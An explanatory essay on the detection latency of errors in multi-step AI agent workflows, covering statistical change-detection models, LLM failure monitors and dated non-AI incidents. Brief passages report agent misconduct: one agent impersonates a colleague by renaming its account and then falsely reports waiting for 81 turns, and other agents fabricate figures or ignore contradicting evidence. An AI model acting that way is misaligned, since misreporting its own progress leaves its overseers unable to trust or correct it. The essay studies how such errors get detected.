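# How long the errors of AI agents go unnoticed in automated workflows, and what shortens that time

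## What it means for an error to go unnoticed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a database or an accounting program and reading what they return. The model works inside a layer of ordinary software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this layer the harness and counts it as part of the agent because it assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls, keeps track of state and schedules checks. An automated workflow chains several such steps, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Earlier steps are upstream and later ones downstream. When an upstream step makes an error, the detection latency is the time until a person or program able to act on the error recognises it. It can be measured in hours or months or, within a single run, in steps or items processed.

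Suppose a workflow has four steps. Step 1 reads supplier invoices and extracts the supplier, date and amount. Step 2 assigns each invoice to an account, such as repairs or office supplies. Step 3 posts it to the general ledger, the company's master record of its transactions. Step 4 writes the monthly report for management. On 3 March a repair firm sends an invoice for $1,300, and step 1 misreads the 1 as a 7. Step 2 assigns the invoice to the right account, repairs. Step 3 records $7,300 as both a cost and a debt to the supplier, and the books balance because both entries have the same wrong amount. In early April, step 4 reports that repair costs have risen and may add a plausible reason.

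The company is invented, but agents already attempt this kind of work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 accounting tasks in ten synthetic companies, including posting vendor bills and reconciling accounts. The best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria. The team had picked tasks on which earlier frontier models scored badly, so this figure doesn't estimate error rates in everyday bookkeeping. The team also used a language model to classify 74 failures of the three best models, and it attributed none of them to tool calls. Typically, the agent found the right documents but used the wrong basis for a later step. One agent mistook a program director's report for a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 of restricted money. Such a mistake may not trigger an error message, because every tool has worked correctly.

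### Why downstream steps accept the wrong amount

None of the later steps in the example uses the invoice. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, describe this as the usual design: each agent receives the previous agent's text without confidence scores or the source documents. In their test pipeline, which produces financial analyses, even the final reviewer has no access to the company filings and can check only whether the text is internally consistent. A report that attributes a rise in repair costs to a $7,300 bill would pass that check.

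Format checks do not help much either. *Maat* (Elina, 2026), a paper from a company that develops a checking layer for agent workflows, distinguishes between a well-formed record and a permitted one. In its demonstration, a pricing step applies a 40% discount where the contract allows 10%. The arithmetic is right and all the fields are present, so the next step issues the invoice. Only a rule that contains the contract's limit stops the invoice. Even a check against such rules might miss the error in the repair bill, because $7,300 is a plausible price and may not break any of them.

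*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines trust as accepted dependence, and adds that the acceptance may be implicit, "even unthinking". It also proposes that one system trusts another to the extent that it lacks any means of tolerating the other's failures. By that measure, step 2 trusts step 1 completely about amounts. This trust resulted from how the steps were connected, and probably nobody at the company decided on it.

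### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and his co-authors wrote about hardware and conventional software, but their three basic terms need little adjustment to fit agents, to which Wang and colleagues apply them directly.

A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. In the example, it might be the model's weakness with one typeface. A fault can lie dormant for months until some input activates it, as the repair firm's invoice did. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. In the example, it is the number 7,300 where 1,300 belongs. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service.

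Whether something counts as a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Step 1 fails on 3 March, when it hands over $7,300. Each step's failure is an external fault for the next step. The workflow fails only in April, when management receives a report with repair costs $6,000 too high. Some errors never make the workflow fail. If the repair firm had withdrawn its invoice and step 3 had reversed the entry before the end of March, the report would have been correct.

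Detection latency therefore starts at the onset, when the error first enters the workflow. Measuring from the visible failure would leave out all of March, when the error takes the least work to correct.

An error is latent until a message or signal indicates its presence. The mechanisms that should produce the signal can go wrong in two ways. They can raise a false alarm, or they can give no signal during a real failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure that gives no signal "unsignaled" and reserve "silent" for a component that delivers no output. Writers on agents use "silent" differently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one agent system in daily use, calls a failure silent while every automated indicator stays green. That is now the more useful sense, because a workflow in this condition often delivers plenty of output.

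### Three waits

Detection latency has three parts, and it helps to keep them separate because different measures shorten them. Let *t*₀ be the onset, *t*₁ the moment when some observable record first contradicts the error, *t*₂ the moment when a signal of the contradiction reaches someone, and *t*₃ the moment when a person or program able to act recognises the error. Then

detection latency = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₂),

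that is, the wait for evidence, the wait for a signal and the wait for recognition.

Suppose the company throws away the scan once step 1 has read it, and settles with the repair firm twice a year. Nothing in the company's records contradicts the $7,300 until the repair firm's statement arrives on 30 June. A program compares the statement with the ledger that night, and a clerk sees the mismatch and understands it the next morning. The wait for evidence lasted 119 days and the other two waits together lasted less than a day, so more alerts or more attentive clerks would not have helped.

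Now suppose the company keeps the scan. From the first minute, the archived scan shows $1,300 and the ledger shows $7,300, but no one compares them until an auditor samples this invoice the following January and spots the difference at once. Nearly all of the ten months passes before anyone gets a signal of the error, and an automatic comparison would have removed that wait.

Or suppose a program does compare the ledger with the original purchase orders every night, and sends an alert on 4 March. The alert joins two hundred others in a queue, most of them false alarms, and the clerk closes it as a price change. In June the repair firm queries the balance and someone reopens the case. The evidence and the signal both came within a day, but recognition took almost four months. Another alert of the same kind would probably have made the queue harder to handle.

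Recorded agent runs also show that the wait for evidence can end without any agent noticing the error or acting on it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the fault entered, so the wait for evidence was zero. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 runs. In 41, an agent's input contained the evidence but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on, much like the clerk with the alert. A language model annotated the runs, and its agreement with human annotators was not checked. The sample includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch errors in runs that end well.

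In one run they recount, from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations in the log showed the mistake, but no human or machine noticed it.

Repair time is counted separately, from the moment the error is recognised and the latency ends. Making the correcting entry for the repair bill takes a few minutes, but replacing the March report and recovering an overpayment may take weeks. An outage is usually measured from the failure to the return of correct service. That period includes both the last part of the detection period and the repair, so its length doesn't show which of them took the time. In the system that Wu studied, detection took ten to a hundred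 times as long as repair. Recognising an error also doesn't guarantee that it will be repaired. Something flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief that had spoiled the old one.

### Healthy to the monitor, broken to the user

A long wait for a signal often has a structural cause, which engineers of large cloud systems call gray failure. Huang and colleagues (2017), drawing on experience with Microsoft's Azure cloud in *Gray Failure*, describe it as a component failure whose symptoms are too subtle to detect quickly and definitely. Their examples include random packet loss, severe slowdowns and software exceptions that do not stop the program. Li and Huang (2024), in a later talk of the same title, argue that a key feature is "differential observability",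 meaning that failure detectors may miss problems that affect the applications that depend on the system.

The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), a review of the 2017 paper, gives a clear example of how this happens. An operator runs test probes inside the datacenter, and they show that the service is healthy. Users outside the datacenter reach the service through a firewall that has been overloaded for the past hour. The probes are accurate, but they miss the problem because their path does not cross the firewall.

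The invoice workflow has the same gap. Its monitor might check that every step finished without an exception, that no invoices are waiting and that the two sides of the ledger agree. All three checks would pass on 3 March, but the system is broken from the point of view of the buildings manager, who opens the report in April and finds $6,000 of repairs she never ordered. Running the monitor every minute instead of every night would not help, because none of its checks depends on the amount being right. It would help to compare the amount with a record that was not derived from the output of step 1, such as the purchase order or the supplier's statement. The ledger can't be used for this because it contains the same error.

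The manager's surprise is evidence of an error, but it helps only if someone who can correct the ledger learns of it. She may assume that a colleague ordered the work and not mention it.

The analogy with cloud computing has a limit. In most of the Azure examples, something measurable got worse, such as speed or the share of packets that arrive, and a better-placed probe could detect it. But when an agent misreads the amount on an invoice, the workflow processes that invoice as quickly and completely as the others, so the error shows only in the content.

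### Why recorded latencies mislead

Most figures for detection latency come from lists of errors that somebody found. This biases them, and the directions conflict.

An incident log leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. If half of a workflow's errors take 10 days to find and the other half take 200, and the company reviews its log after the first 100 days of operation, every entry will show a latency of 10 days, even though the true average is 105 days.

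Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate incubation periods, the time between infection and first symptoms. A case enters the data only once symptoms have appeared, so early in an outbreak the long delays are missing. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) calls this right truncation. It cites an estimate for COVID-19 in early 2020, where the mean incubation period was 3.49 days before adjustment and 4.69 days after. The unadjusted figure would have supported a quarantine of 10 days instead of 14. In a fast-growing epidemic with relatively long delays, the unadjusted mean can be as much as 50% too low. Rapid growth in the use of agents should have a similar effect on incident logs, since a large share of all errors will then be recent, and of those, only the ones found quickly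 will appear in the logs.

Truncation differs from censoring, where the observer knows that a case exists and that its delay has not ended yet. If a researcher plants ten errors in a workflow and four are found, the other six are censored cases, which still carry information. A company with an incident log, by contrast, does not know how many cases are missing. Wu's corpus also lacks the failures that were still unnoticed when the study closed. Wu calls it right-censored, but strictly speaking it is truncated. The epidemiologists' corrections are also harder to apply here than they seem, because they extrapolate to cases that have yet to surface, and some bookkeeping errors never will.

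At the other end of the scale, people seldom record errors that they catch at once. If step 1 rejects its reading of a blurred invoice and reads it again, no one writes an incident report. Wu's corpus excludes such errors by design, because it includes only failures that went through a silent phase and not those that the system's tests stopped beforehand. Leaving out the errors caught at once raises the average time to notice an error, while leaving out the hidden ones lowers it. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out, and one cannot tell from a log alone which is larger.

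The starting point is also uncertain, because investigators usually reconstruct it after the error is discovered. For 88 runs, Wang and colleagues could compare the origin identified by their annotation with the "decisive" mistake that human annotators had previously marked. The two coincided in 40 runs (45%). The origin was earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. They differed partly because the human annotators looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, whereas the origin is the earliest deviation that led to it. A study could reasonably use either step as the onset, and the choice would affect the latency it reports.

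Even with a clear definition, the start of an error may be known only to within a range of dates. If the ledger shows a correct repair bill on 10 February and a wrong one on 3 March, and the log of step 1 is gone, a systematic misreading may have begun at any point in between. Charniga and colleagues advise keeping the full range in the analysis, since replacing it with its midpoint can introduce bias.

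## What mathematical models say about detection delay

Of the three waits that make up detection latency, the wait for a signal is the easiest to model. The models in this section assume that evidence of the error already exists and that the delay ends with the alarm. They leave out any delay after the alarm, such as when a clerk mistakes the error for a price change and closes the alert, so the full latency will usually be longer than the delay they predict.

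### Checks at regular intervals

Suppose an error enters the ledger and stays there until someone corrects it. A check runs every *T* days, and each time it has the same independent probability *p* of finding the error. The error can occur at any moment between two checks, so on average *T*/2 days pass before the first one. On average it takes 1/*p* checks to get one success, which means that 1/*p* − 1 checks fail first, and each failure costs another *T* days. Adding the two parts gives

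mean delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

A careful monthly review that catches an error with probability *p* = 0.9 takes an average of 30 × (1/0.9 − 0.5), or about 18 days, to find it. A crude daily check with *p* = 0.3 takes 2.8 days. The crude check misses seven errors out of ten each time it runs, but it runs 30 times a month. Even a perfect monthly review would have a mean delay of 15 days, because errors would still go unnoticed until the next review. The same arithmetic justifies the daily reconciliations that some financial rules require.

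The formula assumes that repeated checks are independent, but software checks often are not. A program that compares the same two records by the same rule gives the same answer every day. For example, two daily checks might each find 30% of new errors on the first day. The first has a 30% chance of finding each remaining error every day, so it finds 97% of them within ten days. The second always finds one kind of error and can't detect the other 70%, so it never finds more than 30% however long it runs. A one-day test would give both checks the same score, so telling them apart requires leaving the same errors in place for several days.

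Most real checks probably lie between these two. If half of all errors have a 58% chance of discovery each day and the other half have a 2% chance, the average is still 30%, but the mean delay is 25 days instead of 2.8. Nearly all of that delay comes from the errors with a 2% chance. A nightly test that the two sides of the ledger agree has no chance of finding the misread repair bill (*p* = 0).

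### Watching a stream for a change

Monitoring often aims to detect whether errors have become more common. Suppose someone checks every invoice amount against the scan and normally finds 1% of them wrong. Then a large supplier changes its template and the rate rises to 3%. At 100 invoices a day, that is three errors a day on average instead of one. But even at the normal rate, about 8% of days have three or more errors, so an alert set at three would go off falsely about twice a month.

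An alert of this kind judges each day alone and ignores what came before. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe this as a loss of information, which is most costly when the change is small. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum procedure or CUSUM. It keeps a running score:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each checked item changes the score by the logarithm of a ratio: how likely its result is at an error rate of 3%, divided by how likely it is at 1%. A wrong item is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 3, or 1.10. A correct item is slightly less likely (97% against 99%), so it subtracts 0.02.
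3. If the score would fall below zero, it goes back to zero. Otherwise a long good period would build up a large negative balance, and new errors would have to cancel it before they could raise an alarm.
4. When the score reaches a chosen threshold, the procedure raises an alarm.

It takes about 54 correct items to cancel one wrong one. While the error rate stays at 1%, the score falls by 0.009 per item on average, and the resets keep it near zero. At 3% it rises by 0.0132 per item. This average rise is the information that each item carries about the change, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, gives it for any two rates, *p*₀ before the change and *p*₁ after it:

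information per item = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

The threshold controls the false alarms. When nothing has changed, a score that starts from zero has a chance of at most e^(−*h*) of reaching a threshold *h* before it falls back. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives from this that the average interval between false alarms is longer than e^*h* items. For one false alarm per 10,000 checked items, a threshold of ln 10,000 = 9.21 is therefore enough. At 0.0132 per item, the score needs about 700 items to climb that far. In general,

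delay ≈ ln(allowed interval between false alarms) / information per item.

In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) compared rules by their worst-case delay, when the change comes at the least favorable moment and after the least favorable run of data. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that Page's procedure approaches the shortest worst-case delay any rule can achieve as the allowed interval between false alarms grows very long.

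At an interval of 10,000 items, the formula overestimates the delay. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015) point out in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* that a threshold equal to the logarithm is sufficient, and they give more accurate approximations. With these, the threshold in the invoice example falls to about 4 and the mean delay to roughly 270 items. The 700 is thus a first-order estimate, more useful for comparing situations than for predicting when an error will be detected.

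### Size, volume and sampling

Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, computed delays without the logarithmic formula. Their normal error rate is also 1%. In the table below, errors cluster slightly, and the CUSUM raises one false alarm per 17,000 items on average. The last two columns convert their results into days for a company that processes 100 items a day.

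| Error rate rises from 1% to | Checked items before the alarm | Days if the company checks everything | Days if it checks 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,351 | 24 | 470 |
| 2% | 848 | 8.5 | 170 |
| 3% | 322 | 3.2 | 64 |
| 5% | 140 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 10% | 58 | 0.6 | 12 |

A rise in the error rate to 1.5% takes seven times as long to detect as a rise to 3%. So a large failure of the extraction step would show within a day, but a slight worsening could go undetected for weeks even if every invoice were checked.

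Clustered errors can make a CUSUM raise false alarms much more often. Mousavi and Reynolds studied one designed for independent errors, which gave one false alarm per 29,000 items. When neighboring items had a correlation of 0.2, it gave one per 7,000, although the overall error rate was the same. Agents' errors probably cluster too, since one odd template can cause errors throughout a batch of invoices.

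The delay is a number of items, so the calendar time depends on volume. Xie, Zou and their co-authors give the example of a delay of 60 samples, which is two months at one sample a day and one second at 60 samples a second. By the rough formula, the 700 invoices take a week at 100 a day and under two hours at 10,000 a day. This comparison slightly understates the busier company's delay, because one false alarm per 10,000 items would mean one every day. If both companies accept one false alarm per 100 days, the busier one needs an interval of a million items between false alarms. That interval is a hundred times longer, but by the formula the delay grows by only half, to 1,050 items, or two and a half hours.

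Some streams of data are too short for any method to detect errors reliably. Butt studied ratings of traders on a Bitcoin exchange, where the median trader had received two. The study measures success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of cheats found. With two ratings per trader, even an ideal detector that used only those ratings could score at most 0.451 against strategic cheats. Butt's CUSUM reached 95% of that maximum, so a better algorithm could add little. A company that gets two invoices a year from a supplier similarly has too little data to tell reliably whether its agent has trouble with that supplier's layout.

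Checking only 5% of items multiplies the delay by 20, because 14,000 invoices must be processed for 700 to be checked. At 100 a day, that takes 140 days. More errors also reach the ledger. A company that checks every invoice finds all of the 21 or so wrong ones as they come in and can correct them before the alarm. If it checks only 5%, it still finds about 21, but another 400 have gone through to the ledger by then.

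Accepting more false alarms per checked item can recover some of the time lost by checking only a sample. If one invoice in 20 is checked, one false alarm per 10,000 processed invoices equals one per 500 checked invoices, and the rough formula then gives a delay of 94 days. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a scheme by H. F. Dodge that varies the inspection effort instead. The inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction, and returns to full inspection at the first defect. In the invoice example, the first wrong item would turn up after 33 checked invoices on average, or about a week. However, full inspection would also return every 20 days or so when nothing had changed.

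### How far detectors for language models fall short

The bound describes a detector that extracts all the information in its data. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how far real detectors are from it. The detectors had to raise an alarm as soon as a language model's answer began to depart from its source text. Delay was measured in tokens, the word fragments that such models produce one at a time. For one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound is about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught less than a third of the cases, with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens on those. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score that the detectors accumulate, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. A more elaborate way of accumulating the score would not recover the rest.

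The formula also assumes that someone knows how the system normally behaves. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on dialogues with GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule raised alarms in 11 and 16 of them, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift.

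*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports the same problem with agents that ran on small models. A monitor calibrated on one model and moved to another raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance. It worked well after recalibration on healthy runs of the second model. So a company that replaces the model in its extraction step has to measure the normal error rate again, and has no reliable alarm until it does.

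### A single error

If the repair firm's invoice is the only one that step 1 misreads, a CUSUM does not help. The wrong item adds 1.10 to the score, and the next 54 correct ones cancel it. Someone who checks every invoice will find the error without it. Under 5% sampling, the invoice has a one-in-twenty chance of being checked, and later samples will not include it. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should monitor deployed language models with change-point alarms to detect regime changes, such as those that follow a model update, rather than isolated errors.

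In Dubey's agent runs, a monitor applied a CUSUM to the agent's text, uncertainty and actions. When the agent invented a figure in one run, the score stayed flat because the agent had otherwise behaved normally. By contrast, a simple program that recomputed the agent's total from the tool results caught all 26 fabrications that Dubey provoked, and it needed no threshold or later items. But it does need correct tool results, and Dubey notes that catching a plausible but wrong value in them requires an outside reference. The program would include the $7,300 in its total without flagging an error.

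Even when a problem persists, the run may end before enough evidence accumulates to detect it. Dubey also tested the monitors on 771 failed runs from another project. 61% of these runs ended within three steps after the problem began, and neither of the two monitors compared detected any of these failures. In the 7% of runs where at least nine steps remained, the monitor that accumulated evidence detected 51% of the failures, and the one that judged each step alone detected 17%.

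### A small error in a large total

Many companies look only at totals. Suppose monthly repair costs have a standard deviation of $12,000. The extra $6,000 in March then puts the total half a standard deviation above the average. Almost a third of ordinary months are at least that high, so no sensible alert would go off.

If the same overstatement recurs every month, evidence of it accumulates slowly. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, defines the signal-to-noise ratio for a shift in an average as the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation. The information per observation is half the square of that ratio. Here the ratio is 0.5, so each month adds 0.5²/2, or 0.125. With one false alarm allowed every ten years, the rough formula gives a delay of 38 months, and a finer approximation gives about 16. Because the ratio is squared, an error half as large provides a quarter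 of the information.

Medical laboratories face the same limit when they monitor the averages of patients' results to detect instrument faults. According to *Practical application of the patient data-based quality control method*, this works better for substances whose levels naturally vary less. The invoice company can avoid the limit more easily by checking the difference between each invoice and its ledger entry. That difference should always be zero, so normal variation can't obscure a $6,000 discrepancy.

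### Two checkers with one source

Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. But if both work from the output of step 1, they may share blind spots. Suppose 8% of all errors are misread amounts that look plausible in that output, so neither reviewer can detect them. Slightly more than 8% of errors then get past both, even though each still catches 90%. The second reviewer catches only about a fifth of the errors the first one missed, compared with nine tenths if their misses were unrelated. Adding more reviewers who use the same source would catch almost nothing more. Formulas for how long an error survives in a chain of agents can underestimate that time for the same reason if they treat every step as an independent chance to discover the error.

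Dubey's monitors had a common weakness of this kind. They applied different statistical methods to the same measurements of agent behavior and detected only 28% of cases in which an agent received corrupt content. Adding measurements of the content itself raised this to 59%. In another comparison, a language model acting as judge caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of cases of corrupted context. The monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases. A second check that uses different evidence can catch many errors the first misses, even if it is weaker overall.

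### How clinical laboratories use such models

An instrument in a clinical laboratory can start to give plausible but wrong results for every patient. To detect this, staff periodically measure control materials with known values. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* explains that a bias arising between two control measurements may remain undetected while the laboratory issues wrong results. The interval between controls is therefore the *T* of the periodic-check formula, though laboratories have good reason to count it in patients.

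In 2008 Curt Parvin published a model that relates the control schedule to the number of unreliable results a laboratory can expect to release because of an undetected error. According to *Analytical Sigma metrics*, a review of quality tools for laboratories, the model remained obscure for most of a decade because the mathematics was hard. Starting in 2016, Yago and Alcover, and later other researchers, turned it into charts that help a laboratory choose how often to run controls.

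The periodic-check formula gives a rough estimate of how many results a laboratory releases between the start of a lasting error and its detection. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* sets a target of more than 90% for the probability of detecting an error and less than 5% for the probability of rejecting good results. With *p* = 0.9 and one control a day, a laboratory that reports 500 results a day releases about 300 before it detects the error, and one that reports 10,000 releases about 6,000. With a control after every 100 results, both release about 60.

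Large automated laboratories can also hold results back until the next control passes, a practice that *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* calls bracketed control. The detection delay stays the same, but in nine cases out of ten no wrong result is released. However, patients and doctors wait longer for correct results.

Laboratories have been slow to adopt the models. *Internal quality control* reports two worldwide surveys of 700 to 900 laboratories. In 2017, a year after a guideline recommended control plans based on risk, 14% used patient risk to decide how often to run controls, and 49% ran them once a day. In 2021, 54% ran them once a day, and 59% used a rule that flags any control result more than two standard deviations from its target. Chance alone produces such a result in about 5% of control measurements and in 9% of runs with two controls, which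 exceeds the target rate for false rejections.

A company could copy the method by giving its agents test invoices whose correct amounts it already knows. If step 1 had begun to misread a certain typeface, test invoices in that typeface would reveal the problem. Like a laboratory's controls, they would not reveal an isolated error on a real invoice.

### What determines the delay

In the models, the delay depends on six factors. The power of each check and the independence of its source matter most, because if no check can detect an error, or all of them inherit it, the error goes unnoticed indefinitely and the other four factors make no difference. Doubling the frequency of checks or the number of items checked roughly halves the delay. The size of the error has a stronger effect, since halving a small shift can make the delay up to four times as long. Tolerance for false alarms has the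 weakest effect on the wait for a signal, because the wait depends only on its logarithm. A company can therefore make false alarms much rarer while adding little to that wait, and this may well shorten the wait for recognition, which these models leave out.

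## Case reports of data errors with known dates

The models leave out what happens after an alarm. Dated accounts of real errors include it, so they can show which of the three waits accounted for the delay. The six incidents below happened at Knight Capital, a US stock broker; the bank Citigroup; Public Health England, which published England's COVID-19 figures in 2020; the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS); Equifax, a US credit bureau; and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit. None involved an AI agent, but in most of them a program or an organisation accepted data from an earlier step as correct, as the steps of an agent workflow usually do.

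| Incident | Onset | Recognition | Latency | Who noticed, and from what | Earlier evidence that went unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital: runaway share orders (2012) | 1 August, about 8:01 a.m. | 1 August, about 9:30 a.m. | About 1.5 hours | Senior staff, from positions building up in one account | 97 e-mails that named the faulty code |
| Citigroup: $81 trillion credit (2024) | A day in April | The next working day, 90 minutes after posting | Overnight plus 90 minutes | A third employee, from account balances | The original payments, which came to $280 |
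| Public Health England: missing COVID-19 cases (2020) | 25 September or soon after | Night of 2 October | Up to 7 days | The agency; signal unclear | Test results sent to the patients |
| ONS: overstated inflation (2025) | 21 May (publication) | By 5 June | Up to 15 days | Unclear; the transport department corrected its data | Published vehicle statistics; doubts among forecasters |
| Equifax: wrong credit scores (2022) | 17 March | By 6 April | Up to 20 days | Equifax; signal unclear | Correct credit reports |
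| HMRC: wrongly suspended Child Benefit (2025) | Early August | Mid-October | About 10 weeks | HMRC, from claimants' calls | Payroll records; the first weeks of calls |

The latencies are measured from the first wrong output because some of the underlying faults were years older. "Up to" marks cases where the public record gives only a range.

Most such cases become public because they are dramatic. Arise News' *Citigroup Mistakenly Transfers $81 Trillion Instead of $280 to Client*, which retells a Financial Times story, cites an internal report that counted ten near misses of $1 billion or more at the bank in 2024 and thirteen in 2023. A near miss here means that the bank processed a wrong amount but got the money back. The amount in the headline was wrong by a factor of almost 300 billion. US banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so no comprehensive public count exists.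 Six cases that became public because they were dramatic are not enough to estimate an error rate or an average latency. They can show how an error escaped notice, and even one case can refute a general rule, such as that large errors always come to light quickly.

### Warnings that nobody read

Knight's automated router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to the exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, the router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked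 without it.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router and reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. On 27 July its technicians began installing the code in stages on eight servers. One technician missed a server, and nobody checked the work. The fault had no effect until 1 August, when the first orders with the flag arrived.

These first orders were for pre-market trading. From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. The wait for evidence and the wait for a signal were therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the latency was the wait for recognition.

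After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 parent orders and kept sending child orders for each, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, these orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff saw the problem as soon as the market opened, but not its cause. Positions were piling up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an open customer order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, so a viewer had to know them by heart. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from. To fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers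 where it worked correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

The unread e-mails contained the name of the function that staff were looking for. The SEC found that nobody used them to diagnose the problem, even after the market opened. A signal from the step where an error arises can therefore be useful long after someone has noticed the damage, because a wrong total at the end of a workflow does not show which step caused it.

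Knight's staff may not have been careless to ignore the messages. If the same system sent hundreds of harmless ones on an ordinary day, ignoring them was a reasonable habit, and another instruction to read them might have changed little. Comparing the router's input with its output would have been more reliable. This boundary check, made where one step hands its output to the next, could have stopped the orders automatically. One part of Knight's order system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but the router did not receive this information. The SEC listed the missing comparison among the weaknesses in Knight's controls.

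Knight had also had a different kind of warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated price quotes from it on Monday morning. The error cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Two people and one entry

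The Citigroup error began with four payments totaling $280 for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Arise News reports that a sanctions filter blocked them in mid-March 2024. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on this screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not.

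A second official, assigned to check the transaction, approved it for processing the next morning. Ninety minutes after the bank had posted it, a third employee noticed a problem with the account balances. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* gives the same sequence and adds that the reversal took several more hours. Both reports rely on the Financial Times, which had seen an internal account of the event and spoken to two people familiar with it. The reported 90 minutes start at posting, so the full time from the typing error to its detection also includes the night before.

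The first two people worked on the same entry, and the third looked at a different record, where the error had a visible effect. The second approval added no protection, possibly because two reviewers who rely on one source miss the same errors, as in the earlier calculation. The reports do not confirm this explanation, and the second official may have had the $280 at hand but not compared the figures.

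Citigroup said that its "detective controls" had found the error promptly and would also have stopped any money from leaving the bank. No money left, but the error was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, so the incident didn't test whether the controls would have stopped an outgoing payment.

### Harm that its victims could not trace

Knight and Citigroup saw their errors in their own accounts. The errors at Public Health England and Equifax affected people outside those organizations, who had no way to connect the effects to a data error.

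Public Health England used an automated process to load positive COVID-19 results from laboratories into its reporting dashboards. According to the agency's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), the process left out 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October, and the agency identified the problem overnight on Friday 2 October. The Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic*, citing the Press Association, reports that the process could not add more names because an Excel spreadsheet had reached its maximum size.

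The newspaper also quotes a dashboard note explaining that the dates are specimen dates, the days on which the patients took their tests. The results must have arrived later, so the loading probably began to fail after 25 September. Most of the missing cases came from the last few days of the period. The latency was therefore at most a week, and most of the records were late by less than that.

The repair was much faster. The New European's *Test reporting branded shambolic by Labour* reports that the agency had passed all the cases to the contact tracers by 1 a.m. on Saturday. But thousands of people who had been near an infected person may have learned of the contact more than a week late. They could not complain because they did not know that anyone should have called them, and the infected people had no reason to complain because they had received their results as usual.

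The evidence existed from the beginning, because one system held the positive results that it sent to patients and another held the cases on the dashboard. Anyone who had compared the two counts each night, allowing for the normal delay between them, would have found a gap within a day or two. The comparison would not have required judging how many cases were plausible, which matters during an epidemic because a fall in new cases can also be real.

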